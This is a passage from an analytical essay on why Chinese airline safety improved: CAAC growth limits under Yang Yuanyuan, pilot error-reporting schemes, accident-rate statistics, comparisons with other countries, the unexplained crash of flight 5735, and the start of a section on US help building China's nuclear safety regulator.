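Yang's career offers a small test of the two explanations for the airlines' improvement. He had been chief pilot and a vice-president of China Southern before he took over the CAAC's flight standards department in 1998. From 1999 he was the vice-minister in charge of flight safety, so the CAAC already had his knowledge in the three years before the crashes of 2002. His later promotion gave him authority over the whole agency and put his own job at risk. This favours incentives and regulatory authority as the explanation, but the comparison is not clean, because the industry may have been benefiting after 2002 from work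 he began in 1998, and American help also grew after his promotion.

China Daily's *Control pilot hours, airlines told* (2002) reports that by late July 2002 the CAAC had checked the qualifications and skills of some 7,000 pilots and expelled twenty. The CAAC had also ordered twenty large airports to limit how often aircraft took off and landed. Yang told airlines to control pilots' working hours strictly and to ground aircraft that did not meet technical requirements. He later warned that carriers failing to meet the CAAC's requirements would have to leave the market.

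In 2007 Yang, who still flew Boeing 747s as a captain, accompanied the FAA's head, Marion Blakey, on a flight to the mountain airport at Jiuzhaigou. Gusts forced the crew to abandon the first landing. Blakey recalled that Yang looked anxious to take the controls. He told her afterwards that he had not done so because his agency allowed only a few specially trained pilots to land at such airports. Chinese pilots in the 1990s had broken basic rules by flying into violent storms, but here the minister obeyed a rule that kept him from landing the plane.

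Fuller says the 2008 Beijing Olympics added to the urgency. A government expecting crowds of foreign visitors had an obvious motive to avoid a crash. But Beijing had won the Games in 2001, the year before the two disasters. Pasztor does not mention the Games, and Fuller does not link them to any particular measure, so it is only a reasonable guess that they had an effect.

### Growth as the thing that gives way

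The CAAC could also decide how fast airlines grew. It approved aircraft purchases, routes and new carriers, and used each of these powers to enforce safety.

In July 1994, the month after the Xi'an crash, China stopped its airlines from buying more aircraft. Paul Lewis, an aviation reporter in Singapore, wrote that the ban was to last eighteen months while safety and training improved. Ten months later, Flight International (1995) reported that the ban was loosening and that small provincial carriers were ordering and leasing aircraft again. An industry source told the magazine that the ban had never been completely rigid. It seemed to be aimed at keeping small, inexperienced airlines from starting up.

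The CAAC was still holding back Sichuan Airlines, which had agreed to lease three Airbus A320s. Officials reportedly worried about the airline's training and its readiness to operate an aircraft with electronic flight controls. Holding back individual airlines was probably more useful than a complete ban, since an airline that wanted the aircraft had to train people to fly them. Pasztor describes the same bargain on a larger scale, with the CAAC threatening at crucial moments to halt deliveries of new aircraft until a multiyear safety plan was in place and it was confident that airline executives were taking the plan seriously.

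Growth in passenger numbers did slow, from 25% a year between 1991 and 1995 to less than 6% a year between 1996 and 2000, according to Zhang. The CAAC's effort to slow growth was one cause, and the Asian financial crisis of 1997 was probably another. These figures are hard to reconcile with Fuller's remark that the industry kept expanding rapidly in the late 1990s while crash rates stayed high.

After the crashes of 2002, the CAAC banned domestic flights after midnight, which left aircraft idle when they could have earned money. When a regional jet crashed in November 2004, Yang capped the number of aircraft that airlines could add in 2005 at 147. The cap mainly stopped airlines from asking for more. They had already scheduled 147 deliveries, enough to enlarge the fleet by almost 20%, and a CAAC source doubted that the cap would affect new orders, as Francis (2005) reported in *Government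 limits airliner deliveries in bid to improve safety*.

In August 2007 the CAAC set firmer limits. It suspended applications to form new airlines until 2010 and cut 336 flights to and from Beijing, which lowered the peak there from more than 60 flights an hour to 58. China Daily's *China to suspend applications for new airlines* (2007) reported that the CAAC cited shortages of pilots, airspace and airport capacity. Yang also told FlightGlobal that new carriers should wait until the CAAC's own oversight was stronger. China had 24 airlines, compared with more than 100 in the United States, and Yang thought 20 to 30 was about right.

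Under him, the CAAC also increased the experience a pilot needed before flying passengers or becoming a captain. The Busan crash had shown why this mattered. The captain kept descending after losing sight of the runway, and the first officer, who had flown only twice before as a 767 co-pilot, was too preoccupied with the weather to warn him in time. China had a strong commercial reason to lower its standards, because it needed nearly 9,000 new pilots within a few years.

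William Voss, president of the Flight Safety Foundation, an international nonprofit, saw a general method in these measures, writing in AeroSafety World (2007) that China was "holding safety as a constant, and letting the rate of growth be the variable". He thought it was no coincidence that the country had had no airline accident since 2004. Voss's description is somewhat too neat, because passenger and cargo traffic still grew by 19.5% in the first half of 2007. Yang was slowing rapid growth, not stopping it, and that growth may have helped him, since airlines with so much to gain from expanding would accept a lot to keep permission to expand.

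None of this came from American advisers. In the United States, the FAA handles safety and the transportation secretary's office handles the industry's economics, so it is not the FAA's role to decide how many airlines the country needs. Voss pointed out that Yang's authority covered both.

On 9 October 2007, the day before Pasztor's article appeared, Andrew Steinberg, an assistant secretary at the US Department of Transportation, told visitors from the CAAC and Chinese airlines why Americans kept safety oversight separate from economic concerns. He said a strong and independent safety agency "will never subordinate its objectives to economic concerns". He had noted the flight cuts at Beijing with interest, but said that American experience led him to question limiting flights to relieve congestion. According to *Remarks of Andrew B. Steinberg* (2007), such limits don't work well in the long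 run.

Steinberg was talking about delays, and he may have been right. Charging airlines more to fly at busy hours, the remedy his department was studying, would move flights around more efficiently than a cap. But a cap also reduces the load on controllers and crews while a country trains more of them, which was a large part of the CAAC's purpose. The 1997 joint review had recommended more resources to keep up with growth, and Yang also slowed the growth.

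The FAA also made growth conditional on safety, though more so for foreign airlines than for American ones. It let airlines from a Category II country keep their existing flights to the United States but not add new ones.

Steinberg's worry about combining the two kinds of power is still partly justified. A freeze on new airlines protects the existing ones, including the big state-owned groups, whether or not it protects passengers. The 2007 suspension also exempted airlines that flew Chinese-made aircraft in western and northeastern China, which looks more like industrial and regional policy than safety policy. Yang admitted to FlightGlobal that low-cost carriers had fair complaints about the limits on their prices and routes. Power over growth serves safety when the person who holds it has to answer for crashes, but a minister whose career depended on traffic figures could use it to excuse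 an unsafe airline.

The CAAC continued to punish airlines by limiting their growth after Yang. In 2008 pilots at China Eastern, unhappy about pay, exhausting schedules and contracts that bound them for life, flew 18 flights back to Kunming without letting the passengers off at their destinations. The CAAC fined the airline about $215,000 and took away some of its domestic routes, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Skies not so bright for China pilots*. Later it cut the flying time of China United Airlines by 10% and barred it from adding routes. The violations it cited included a mid-flight fight between two crew members, according to Mai in *Chinese airline punished for safety violations denies its two pilots brawled*.

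The clearest example of a flight cut outweighing a fine is from 2018. An Air China co-pilot switched off the air conditioning by mistake while trying to keep his e-cigarette smoke out of the cabin, and the crew made an emergency descent. The CAAC fined the airline 50,000 yuan, about $7,500, which was trivial for a company of its size. It also cut Air China's Boeing 737 flights by 10% (Hong Kong Free Press, 2018). 737s made up more than 40% of the fleet, so the airline lost something like 4% of its flying if its 737s were about as busy as the rest. Its shares fell by more than 2% the next morning.

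### Punishing the mistake or punishing the silence

All these pressures worked on people who wanted to avoid blame, and a regulator who relies on blame may stop hearing about problems. Yang was open with foreigners about crashes and let American investigators visit the 2004 site within hours. He told FlightGlobal that pilots and cabin crew brought him complaints while he was flying, and that this helped him. But the minister was not usually on board to hear about it when a co-pilot landed too hard.

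Ding described to AI2050 the difference between protecting people who report errors and punishing those who stay silent. A pilot who cares only about penalties will report an error when *R* is smaller than *p* × *S*, where *R* is the penalty the pilot expects after reporting, *S* is the penalty if managers discover an unreported error, and *p* is the chance that they discover it. American practice lowers *R*, and the Chinese remedy that Ding heard about raises *S*. Flight-data monitoring, in which airline staff review recordings of ordinary flights to find risky ones, raises *p*.

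China adopted monitoring early, when the CAAC required airlines in 1997 to fit recorders whose data staff could retrieve quickly after any flight. In early 2009, when *Fairly Disciplined* (Rosenkrans, 2009) described the results in China, only 20 of 68 comparable American airlines analysed such data, all voluntarily. But the CAAC let each Chinese airline decide how to use the recordings, and many used them to discipline pilots. Managers could fine or suspend crews and circulate their names to the other pilots.

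Shanghai Airlines did this from 2000 to 2004. Fan Haixiang, who ran its flight training, told Rosenkrans that crews said as little as possible when staff asked them what had happened, and that the information staff did get was often two or three weeks old. He said managers punished captains for first officers' mistakes, so captains stopped letting first officers fly, and first officers lost the practice they needed to become safe captains. Frank Hankins, a Boeing training captain working in China, said pilots felt that the "QAR police", named after the recorder's initials, were looking over their shoulders, and that this badly damaged their judgement.

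A crew that reported itself could expect about the same treatment as a crew that was caught, so *R* in the formula was about as large as *S*. Keeping quiet left some chance of not being caught. In 2004 the airline's pilots filed four reports.

The CAAC noticed a problem and in 2003 called on airlines to stop using the data for punishment. Fan read the foreign safety literature, visited airlines in several Western countries, and presented his ideas at an international seminar in 2004, where the audience asked why he wanted to keep any punishment. His superiors insisted on naming the pilots in the most serious cases. The scheme that Shanghai Airlines tried in 2005 and fully adopted in 2006 was a compromise, as its treatment of hard landings shows. The figures give the force of the landing in multiples of gravity.

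| Force of landing | Typical Chinese airline | Shanghai Airlines' scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.4 | Managers counsel the crew | Staff only track the trend, if the crew reports within 48 hours, the data confirm the report and the crew has had no similar event in 12 months |
| 1.6 | Managers may fine, suspend or name the crew | Staff counsel the crew and keep their names from middle managers, unless they failed to report |
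| 1.8 | Managers may fine, suspend or name the crew | The airline disciplines the crew but does not name them to other pilots, unless it happens again or they failed to report |
| 2.0 | Managers may fine, suspend or name the crew | The airline suspends, retrains and names the crew, and may fine them, whether they reported or not |

For most events the scheme protects crews who speak up and penalises those who don't, so it combines the American method with the one Ding described. Reports rose from 4 in 2004 to 262 in 2005, 540 in 2006 and 716 in 2007. Fan said the rate of risky events in the flight data did not rise, which suggests the events had been happening all along. Many reports concerned landings that pilots had wrongly suspected of being too hard. This is also a good sign, because people who expect punishment do not volunteer their doubts. Captains also became comfortable letting first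 officers fly again. All of this evidence comes from the official who designed the scheme and covers a single airline.

Middle managers disliked it. One, who was responsible for two fleets of Boeing 737s, asked Fan for the name of a pilot who had made a mistake. When Fan asked why, the manager said that if the pilot came from another fleet, it was someone else's problem. Fan had told his superiors that managers would look for the causes of a problem only once they could no longer punish the pilot.

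A punitive system has advantages. Orders travel fast, and managers can enforce a rule without their staff's trust when a machine records every breach. Fan said that even pilots who had made big mistakes often accepted punishment as right. Punishment works badly where *p* is small. The recorder registers every hard landing, but not a mechanic's skipped step or a crew's exhaustion. A heavier penalty for hiding these frightens few people, because they do not expect to be found out. To get such problems reported, airlines have to give people a reason other than fear. They also have to protect those who report almost completely, because a pilot on a lifetime contract, which only a very large payment can break, has little defence against a manager who bears a grudge.

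Chinese regulators have never quite chosen between punitive and non-punitive approaches to safety. Fang Jun, a CAAC official, told Rosenkrans that some airlines still used flight data mainly to punish, and that new guidance would forbid this. Yet *Strengthen Behavior and Discipline Construction of Aviation Safety Staff* (2021), a paper by the Chinese delegation for an ICAO regional meeting, describes building a "just" safety culture through numerical scores for staff behaviour and lists of misconduct. In northeastern China, where the authorities had scored pilots, mechanics and controllers, events caused by human error fell by 59% between the third and fourth quarters of 2020, and there were none in December.

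Crews may have become more careful, but no large aviation region eliminates human error within a few months, and staff whose scores depend on errors have a reason to report fewer of them. Serious errors would still show up in the flight data, so underreporting is mainly a concern for errors that only the people involved know about. Xiamen Airlines now encourages staff to report safety concerns without fear of retribution, according to *Safety Leadership in Practice*, a largely promotional account published by IATA, the international airline association.

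## What the accident record shows about the cause

Airliner crashes are so rare that a single one can change a country's average for a decade. China had several disasters in the 1980s. A jet hit a mountain near Guilin in 1982, killing all 112 people aboard, and an airliner crashed near Chongqing in January 1988, killing 108.

The worst stretch came a few years later. In the second half of 1992, five crashes killed 310 people, slightly more than a fifth of that year's air deaths worldwide, according to the Los Angeles Times. Two of the five aircraft were helicopters and one was a chartered plane. Facts and Details' *Air Accidents and Safety Concerns in China*, a compilation of press reports, lists 76 deaths in 1993, and another 160 died at Xi'an in June 1994. The total is 546 deaths in about two years, close to the 550 that Pasztor gives for the worst period.

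The table lists the main fatal crashes of Chinese airliners since 1992. Sources differ by a few deaths for several of them.

| Date | Place | Aircraft | Deaths | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1992 | Nanjing | Russian-built jet | 107 | Officials blamed slack controls and broken rules |
| November 1992 | Near Guilin | Boeing 737 | 141 | Officials blamed slack controls and broken rules |
| June 1994 | Xi'an | Tupolev Tu-154 | 160 | Mechanics wrongly reconnected the autopilot |
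| May 1997 | Shenzhen | Boeing 737 | 35 | Landing in bad weather |
| February 1999 | Near Wenzhou | Tupolev Tu-154 | About 60 | Crashed while coming in to land |
| June 2000 | Wuhan | Chinese-built turboprop | About 50 | Flew into a thunderstorm |
| April 2002 | Busan, South Korea | Boeing 767 | 129 | Captain descended without seeing the runway |
| May 2002 | Off Dalian | MD-82 | 112 | Arson by a passenger |
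| November 2004 | Baotou | Bombardier CRJ-200 | About 54 | Probably ice on the wings |
| August 2010 | Yichun | Embraer 190 | More than 40 | Missed the runway at night in fog |
| March 2022 | Guangxi (flight 5735) | Boeing 737-800 | 132 | China has published no finding |

After the Yichun crash, officials found that 100 pilots at the airline's parent company had falsified their flying histories. The CAAC had raised its experience requirements, which gave pilots and their short-handed employers a reason to invent experience.

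### Rates, and what they leave out

China now reports a very low accident rate. The CAAC's bulletin for 2024, posted by China's Ministry of Transport, gives a ten-year average of 0.024 major accidents per million flights. That is one accident in about 42 million flights, which must be the crash of flight 5735.

World figures are higher but count more kinds of accident. IATA (2026) reports one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights in 2021–2025, or about 0.18 per million. A decade earlier it was one in 3.5 million, according to the Chinese version of the same release, *国际航协发布 2025 年全球商业航空安全报告* (2026). ICAO's rate for 2025 alone was 0.11 per million, down from 0.27 the year before, according to The Bangladesh Monitor's *Fewer air accidents in 2025, fatalities rise on catastrophic crashes* (2026). That drop reflects a fall from ten fatal crashes to four, and counts that small vary a lot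 from year to year, so it does not mean that flying became more than twice as safe.

Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) allows a longer comparison. The figures are fatal accidents per million departures, grouped by the airline's home region.

| Region | 1996–2005 | 2006–2015 | 2016–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia and Pacific | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Middle East | 2.10 | 0.61 | 0.23 |
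| South America | 1.80 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Europe and North Atlantic | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| North and Central America and Caribbean | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.09 |

Boeing leaves out jets built in China or the former Soviet Union, aircraft weighing less than about 27 tonnes, sabotage, and crashes whose cause is still undetermined. Under those rules, only four of the eleven crashes listed above would count: Guilin, Shenzhen, Busan and Yichun. Flight 5735 is also missing from Boeing's figures. Boeing attributes practically none of the region's 550 deaths since 2016 to the cruise or descent, and the 132 people on that flight would have made up almost a quarter of the total.

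Boeing also omits the June 2025 Air India crash for now. Adding both would raise the Asia-Pacific rate from 0.08 to about 0.11, above North America's.

### Could it have been luck?

Pasztor wrote in October 2007 that no Chinese jetliner had crashed since Baotou, although the country's airlines had flown more than 8.5 million hours. He called this statistically the world's best performance over those three years.

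If crashes happen at random at a rate of *r* per million hours, the chance of seeing none in 8.5 million hours is e^(−8.5*r*). This chance falls to 5% when 8.5*r* is about 3, so *r* is about 3/8.5, or 0.35. An airline industry with a higher true rate would have had less than a 5% chance of flying those hours without a crash. The 95% upper bound is therefore about 0.35 crashes per million hours, and the true rate could be anywhere below it.

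The accident rate for the 1990s has to be estimated. Chinese airlines flew 1.2 million hours in one year of the mid-1990s, probably 1995, according to the trade magazine Airline Business. If hours grew in line with Zhang's passenger figures, the decade's total was about 10 million. Pasztor counts "nearly a dozen" deadly accidents in the 1990s, so the rate was about 1.1 per million hours, more than three times the upper bound. At that rate, the chance of flying 8.5 million hours without a crash would have been roughly one in ten thousand, so Chinese flying had become safer.

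The evidence that Chinese airlines had become safer than American ones is much weaker. *U.S. Air Carrier Safety Data* lists 34 fatal accidents in the 1990s and seven from 2002 to 2005. Assuming an average speed of 400 miles an hour, the rate was about 0.24 per million hours in the 1990s and 0.09 in the later years. If Chinese airlines had been as safe as American ones were in 2002–2005, they would still have had a 46% chance of flying 8.5 million hours without a fatal accident. Their accident rate could also have been three times the American one and stayed below the upper bound.

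The count also begins the day after a crash. Any period that starts just after the latest crash contains no crashes, however safe or unsafe the airlines are, so only its length is informative. Starting one day earlier would include the Baotou crash, and one crash in 8.5 million hours is compatible with a rate of up to 0.56 per million hours. Newspapers also write about whichever country has the best record, and in any three years some country must have it.

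American airline data give reason not to read too much into such runs. In Flight Safety Foundation's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000), Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang calculated that the chance of dying on a randomly chosen flight with the big American domestic carriers in 1987–1996 was one in 6.5 million. USAir's passengers faced five times the risk of the others, but even if all the carriers had been equally safe, there was an 11% chance that the unluckiest would do that badly. In the previous decade, USAir's risk had been about a fifth of the others'.

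Barnett and Wang also objected to rates based on flying hours, because most accidents happen near the ground. A country whose flights get longer will seem safer even if nothing else has changed. For China, this problem matters less than the small number of crashes, since even a large change in flight length could not explain the difference between 1.1 and 0.35.

### The timing test

By March 1997 China's safety rules were largely in place, American training had been going on for fifteen years, and the FAA and CAAC had jointly concluded that Chinese oversight met international standards. The Shenzhen crash happened two months later, and five more crashes by November 2004 brought the death toll since the review to about 440.

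The best argument for incentives is that the written know-how hardly changed between 1997 and 2002. In 2002 the CAAC got a new head, and the power he held and what he stood to lose also differed from before. Two and a half years later the crashes nearly stopped, with only one in the next seventeen years. On this reading, the foreigners had taught most of what they had to teach before it did much to improve safety.

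The reply is that training takes years to show results. A FlightGlobal editorial from around 2000 gave this explanation for why a decade of intense safety work worldwide had ended with more fatal accidents than the decade before. It described the programmes as "slow-acting cures" because they set out to change attitudes. If that is right, Yang got the credit for courses that pilots had taken in the mid-1990s.

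The age of the captain at Busan counts against this. He was 32, so he had learned to fly airliners in the 1990s, when the foreign courses were already running, yet he still descended after losing sight of the runway. But he may never have attended one of those courses, and a single captain is weak evidence about thousands.

Chinese flying had become much safer before 2002, which is a bigger problem for both sides. Between mid-1992 and mid-1994, 546 people died, compared with only about 150 in the seven years from 1995 to 2001, when traffic was heavier. Airline Business reported that the year with 1.2 million flight hours was the first since 1987 in which Chinese airlines had lost no aircraft and no lives, and that the airlines had tied managers' bonuses to safety.

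That first improvement came quickly. The Xi'an crash was in June 1994, Boeing offered free courses within days, and the government stopped airlines from buying aircraft in July. The courses could hardly have changed how thousands of crews flew by 1995, but a freeze on expansion works at once because it keeps inexperienced pilots out of new aircraft. The FlightGlobal article gave the same explanation, reporting that the government slowed growth so that training could catch up and that safety "improved markedly". Incentives and regulatory authority explain such a rapid improvement better than know-how does.

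The later gain is harder to establish. Chinese airlines had three fatal crashes in roughly 10 million hours from 1995 to 2001, or 0.3 per million. At that rate, they would have had about an 8% chance of flying the 8.5 million hours after Baotou without one. Most statisticians would not rule out luck at those odds, so the crash record alone does not prove that Yang's CAAC did better than its predecessor. Zhang's incident figures do not prove it either. They halved before 2002 and then stayed level, and Barnett and Wang found that American carriers with more incidents did not have higher death rates.

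Governments also tend to replace officials after an unusually bad run. China replaced its aviation chief, Liu Jianfeng, after two crashes in less than a month, one of them caused by arson. The next few years would probably have been better even if he had kept his post. Deaths would probably have fallen after 1994 anyway too, but they fell too steeply for this to explain the whole drop.

### Newer aircraft and a safer world

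Chinese airlines also replaced their aircraft. In a Beijing speech from about 2007, published on IATA's website, the head of IATA said China's fleet was 6.3 years old on average, compared with 12 for the world. Rapid growth had put inexperienced crews in the air, but it had also added many new aircraft to the fleet.

Newer aircraft do crash less. The first generation of Boeing 737s had 0.87 crashes that destroyed the aircraft and killed someone per million departures. The second generation, from the 1980s, had 0.27, and the third, which includes the 737-800, had 0.08. Airbus' *Fatal Accidents* also credits each new generation of technology with lowering the rate. But both companies sell new aircraft, and newer models tend to fly for richer airlines and in safer decades, so the figures overstate how much the aircraft themselves reduce crashes.

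Soviet-built jets account for three of the crashes in the list, including the deadliest. But Western-built aircraft crashed too, including a Boeing 767, an MD-82, a Bombardier and an Embraer that Chinese airlines lost after 2000. Better aircraft probably helped a lot with crashes like the one at Xi'an, but less with crashes like the one at Busan, where the crew made errors in a working aircraft.

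Navigation equipment is a similar case. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2007) attributed safer flying, even in poorer countries, to cockpit instruments that keep aircraft clear of mountains in poor visibility and to engines so reliable that many pilots never see one fail. Such instruments have know-how built into them, so an airline benefits without understanding how they work, provided its crews obey the warnings.

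China has taken precise satellite navigation further than most countries. By the end of 2024, 258 of its 263 airports had approach procedures based on it, and 35 airports in difficult terrain had the most demanding version. American regulators were visiting by 2007 to learn how China used these methods at remote airfields. Most of this equipment arrived too late to explain why crashes fell in 1995, but it better explains how the safety record has held up through so much growth in air travel since.

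The strongest alternative to an explanation specific to China is that flying became safer almost everywhere. In Boeing's figures, the fatal accident rate in Asia and the Pacific fell by a factor of almost nine between 1996–2005 and 2016–2025. South America's fell by as much, and the Middle East's by slightly more. South America and the Middle East improved without Yang Yuanyuan, though they did have newer aircraft, ICAO audits and, in some countries, pressure from the FAA. China also makes up a large part of the Asia-Pacific figure, so comparing it with the region partly compares it with itself.

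China stands out for how early it improved. Boeing told Pasztor that the accident rate of Chinese airlines fell about tenfold between the mid-1990s and 2007. Over roughly the same decade, the risk of death on a flight in the developing world fell fourfold, from one in 500,000 to one in 2 million, according to AVweb's *Some Say FAA Safety Goals Achieved*. China's lead was probably smaller than these figures suggest, because Boeing's comparison starts in an exceptionally bad period and measures accidents rather than deaths. Still, fatality rates in Africa and parts of the former Soviet Union got worse in those years, so a country could not count on improving with the world trend.

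### South Korea, Indonesia and India

Other countries received similar help or pressure, and their results ought to separate the explanations better than China's record can.

South Korea comes closest to being a second success. Facts and Details lists five fatal crashes at Korean Air between 1987 and 1997, among the most of any airline. In April 1999 the American airline Delta suspended its partnership with Korean Air, which lost passengers and prestige as a result. In 2000 Korean Air hired a Delta executive to run its flight operations. The FAA downgraded the country's safety rating to Category II in August 2001 and restored it that December, after the government hurriedly strengthened its regulator.

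Korean Air's last fatal crash was in December 1999, twenty months before the downgrade, so the FAA's rating cannot have ended the crashes, though it may have kept the government from relaxing. Korean Air lost a valuable partner and then, within about a year, brought in a foreign expert. China followed the same pattern on a larger scale. In both cases, nobody tried one without the other, so it remains unclear which improved safety. South Korea's later record also includes the crash of a Jeju Air 737 at Muan in December 2024, which killed 179 people.

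Indonesia was under this pressure for much longer. The FAA downgraded its safety rating in 2007, and the European Union banned its airlines the same year. At about that time, FlightGlobal argued that a country with a consistently bad record could improve it quickly if it had money for oversight and an autonomous authority with the legal power to suspend airlines. Indonesia did not regain its FAA rating until 2016. A Lion Air 737 MAX then crashed in 2018, killing 189 people, and a Sriwijaya Air 737 crashed in 2021, killing 62. A design flaw in the MAX was a main cause of the Lion Air crash, so that crash is weaker evidence about Indonesian oversight.

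Losing access to foreign markets was not enough to make Indonesia improve as fast as South Korea, probably because an incentive aimed at a government affects an airline only if the regulator has the power to act on it. FlightGlobal reported that Nigeria had just given its regulator this kind of power and had suspended or cancelled more than twenty operators' certificates. But that power does not guarantee safety on its own. The FAA gave Nigeria its top rating in 2010, and two years later a Dana Air jet crashed in Lagos, killing everyone aboard.

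India is the most interesting case, because the FAA wanted to use China as its model there. India has a free press, courts that will hear complaints against the government, and English-language rules close to the international text. The FAA still downgraded India's safety rating in January 2014, largely because the Indian regulator had too few qualified inspectors, and restored it in April 2015.

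Since 2007 India has had three major crashes: Mangalore in 2010, Kozhikode in 2020 and Ahmedabad in 2025. China has had two, with roughly four times as many flights. If flights in both countries were equally safe, there would still be about a 6% chance that India would have at least three of the five crashes, so the comparison suggests, but doesn't prove, that flying is safer in China. It also counts against the idea that a free press and an independent judiciary are what make a country's airlines safe.

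### Flight 5735

China Eastern flight 5735 was cruising from Kunming to Guangzhou on 21 March 2022 when it dived into a hillside in Guangxi, killing all 132 people aboard. International guidelines call for a preliminary report within 30 days and a final one ideally within a year. If the final report is late, investigators are supposed to issue a statement on each anniversary. The CAAC last did so in March 2024, according to The Star's *Plane crash still unsolved after four years* (2026).

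The CAAC has publicly ruled out several possible causes of the crash but has not said what caused it. In April 2022 it reported that the crew were qualified, the aircraft was properly maintained, the weather was fine and there were no dangerous goods on board. According to Aviation A2Z, the 2024 update called the crash "very complicated and rare" and ruled out much the same causes. The CAAC refused a request for more details under China's disclosure rules, saying that releasing them could "endanger national security and social stability".

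Most of what the public knows about the final minutes came from the United States. The US National Transportation Safety Board had helped to read the flight recorder because the aircraft and engines were American, and on 1 May 2026 it released the data in response to a public records request. According to an Associated Press report in the San Mateo Daily Journal (2026), someone cut off the fuel to both engines, and the aircraft went into a nosedive and rolled through a full circle. An accidental shut-off is very unlikely, because the fuel levers lock in place and a pilot has to pull them out before they will move.

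The control wheels moved back and forth during the roll. Jeff Guzzetti, a former American crash investigator, thought this looked like two people fighting over the controls. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the movements pointed to an intentional act, but that the evidence of a struggle was not conclusive.

The data do not show who moved the levers or why. The flight data recorder lost power at 26,000 feet, but the cockpit voice recorder had a battery and kept running, and its recording probably identifies who was doing what. The Americans did not release a transcript, and under international practice China decides whether to release one.

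Late final reports are common. *Half of International Air Accident Probes Lack Final Reports* (Ryan, 2026) describes industry groups' complaints that the delays deprive airlines of chances to improve. India has not published its final report on the Ahmedabad crash, which killed 241 of the 242 people aboard and 19 on the ground. Its government told parliament in July that the report was not late, according to Xinhua's *Indian gov't says no defects found in fuel switch* (2026). But within a month of the crash, India's preliminary report disclosed that the fuel switches had moved to cut-off and described what one pilot asked the other. The equivalent fact about flight 5735 took four years to become public, and it came from a foreign government.

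If a pilot did crash the aircraft deliberately, flight 5735 resembles the Dalian arson more than the Busan crash, and it is weak evidence about Chinese training or maintenance. Western airlines face the same danger, as when a Germanwings pilot deliberately flew an airliner into the French Alps in 2015. Pilots in many countries hide mental illness because they fear losing their medical certificates and pay, and a system that relies on punishment is unlikely to make them more open.

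The secrecy is a step backwards. In 1992 Chinese officials would not let foreigners inspect the wreckage near Guilin or retrieve the recorder. In 2004 Yang had foreign investigators at the Baotou site within hours. Marion Blakey of the FAA said in 2007 that the Chinese had recognised early that there was "no place for secrets" in aviation safety. The airlines have stayed safe since then, but the authorities have not kept up this openness for a crash they find embarrassing.

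### What the aviation case supports

Chinese airlines have become far safer since the early 1990s, and luck cannot explain the improvement. Foreign know-how alone did not cause it. American courses had been running for ten years before the 1992 crashes, and China still lost two airliners within a month five years after the CAAC's rules had passed a joint review.

These cases don't show that know-how was unimportant, because none had strong incentives without foreign know-how. Every country that improved flew Western aircraft, followed ICAO's rules and employed people trained by foreigners. Yang used his authority partly to ask for more courses, and Korean Air hired people from its American partner after losing the partnership. The cases best fit the explanation that neither incentives nor know-how works without the other. Voss (2007) credited China's record to a regulator with the authority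 to act and the resources to follow through. Fuller's lesson for the Marron Institute was that an accountable executive can bring change quickly, and that copying rules that already work saves much trial and error.

China's needs changed over time. In 1982 the CAAC needed to learn how a regulator judges airworthiness, and no incentive would have taught it that quickly. By the mid-1990s it had the rules but lacked the inspectors, the experienced crews and the power to make airlines delay growth until it had them. Help with writing rules mattered most in the first period. In the second, limiting growth seems to have done more than any training course. The best evidence for this is the steep fall in deaths after 1994.

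The accident record can't show how much of China's aviation safety improvement came from foreign help and how much from tougher regulation, because the two arrived together in 1994 and again after 2002. Part of the improvement came from neither, since South America and the Middle East improved about as much over a longer period. Newer aircraft and international rules would eventually have produced some of the improvement, but Chinese policy probably brought it about several years sooner, when Chinese airlines were carrying more people every month.

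## How China's nuclear reactor regulator was built with foreign help

China had a nuclear safety regulator before it had a working nuclear power station, whereas its airlines flew for decades before they had a regulator that did not also run them. The government founded the nuclear regulator in 1984, and the first stations, Qinshan in Zhejiang and Daya Bay in Guangdong, began commercial operation ten years later, according to *Nuclear Power in China* (Andrews-Speed, 2023). American help began in 1981, before the regulator existed, when the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American reactors, signed a protocol on nuclear safety with China.

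### Learning to regulate

In a history of the cooperation in the Foreign Service Journal, Yanliang Pan writes that the United States helped China build its regulatory capacity "nearly from scratch". By the late 1980s, Chinese safety specialists were spending months or years at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and American national laboratories. They later took senior posts in China's nuclear establishment and introduced American practices.

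Hosting foreign staff was a cheap way to help. According to the NRC's own history of the programme, the agency spent only about ten person-years on foreign assistance in 1980. Its predecessor had let foreign regulators work in its offices while their governments or the IAEA paid for them. Officials there argued that this protected the reputation of American technology and gave the agency free labour from highly educated people. The arrangement also suits knowledge that is hard to write down, because someone who works beside licence reviewers for six months sees which of a manufacturer's answers they reject.

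In 1985 the IAEA and China's nuclear safety regulator held a seven-week seminar in which 44 foreign experts lectured in English to 67 Chinese specialists, who then had to pass examinations. The regulator described it as the largest international academic event on nuclear safety that China had organised. The University of Michigan later agreed to train engineers selected by China's state nuclear company. The University Record's *College of Engineering will train Chinese students in nuclear reactor safety, engineering* reported that China had only three university departments of nuclear engineering at the time, and that the programme would expose the students to American safety culture, the shared habits that lead people to put safety first.

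China based its nuclear safety rules on the IAEA's standards, which suited a country that was buying Canadian, French and Russian reactors as well as designing its own. One supplier country's rules would probably have fitted the other designs badly. But the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to People's Republic of China* (2010), a review by foreign regulators, found that officials had sometimes delayed Chinese rules because they expected the IAEA to revise its own, and advised China not to wait.

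### Licensing the AP1000

The cooperation became much closer when China bought the AP1000, a Westinghouse reactor that nobody had yet built. The US government endorsed the sale in 2006. The NRC had already certified the design, but China's nuclear safety regulator had to license the first plants and inspect their construction before American regulators had done either at home.

On 31 January 2007, two senior NRC officials met their Chinese counterparts to discuss what help China wanted. Dunn Lee (2007) reported the requests to the NRC's commissioners in *Dunn Lee and Holahan Trip Report*. The table compares the requests with what happened over the next three years.

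| What China asked for in 2007 | What followed |
|---|---|
| All NRC documents on reviewing and approving the AP1000 | The NRC suggested starting with these, because they already existed |
| Computer codes for simulating accidents | The two sides signed an agreement in 2009, and NRC staff gave training on some codes in 2010 |
| NRC comments on China's own safety evaluations | NRC staff ran seminars on reviewing the design |
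| Three to six months of on-the-job training in the United States | The NRC had hosted 27 Chinese staff for extended training by March 2010 |
| American experts on Chinese inspections | The first two NRC inspectors arrived on exchange in April 2010 |

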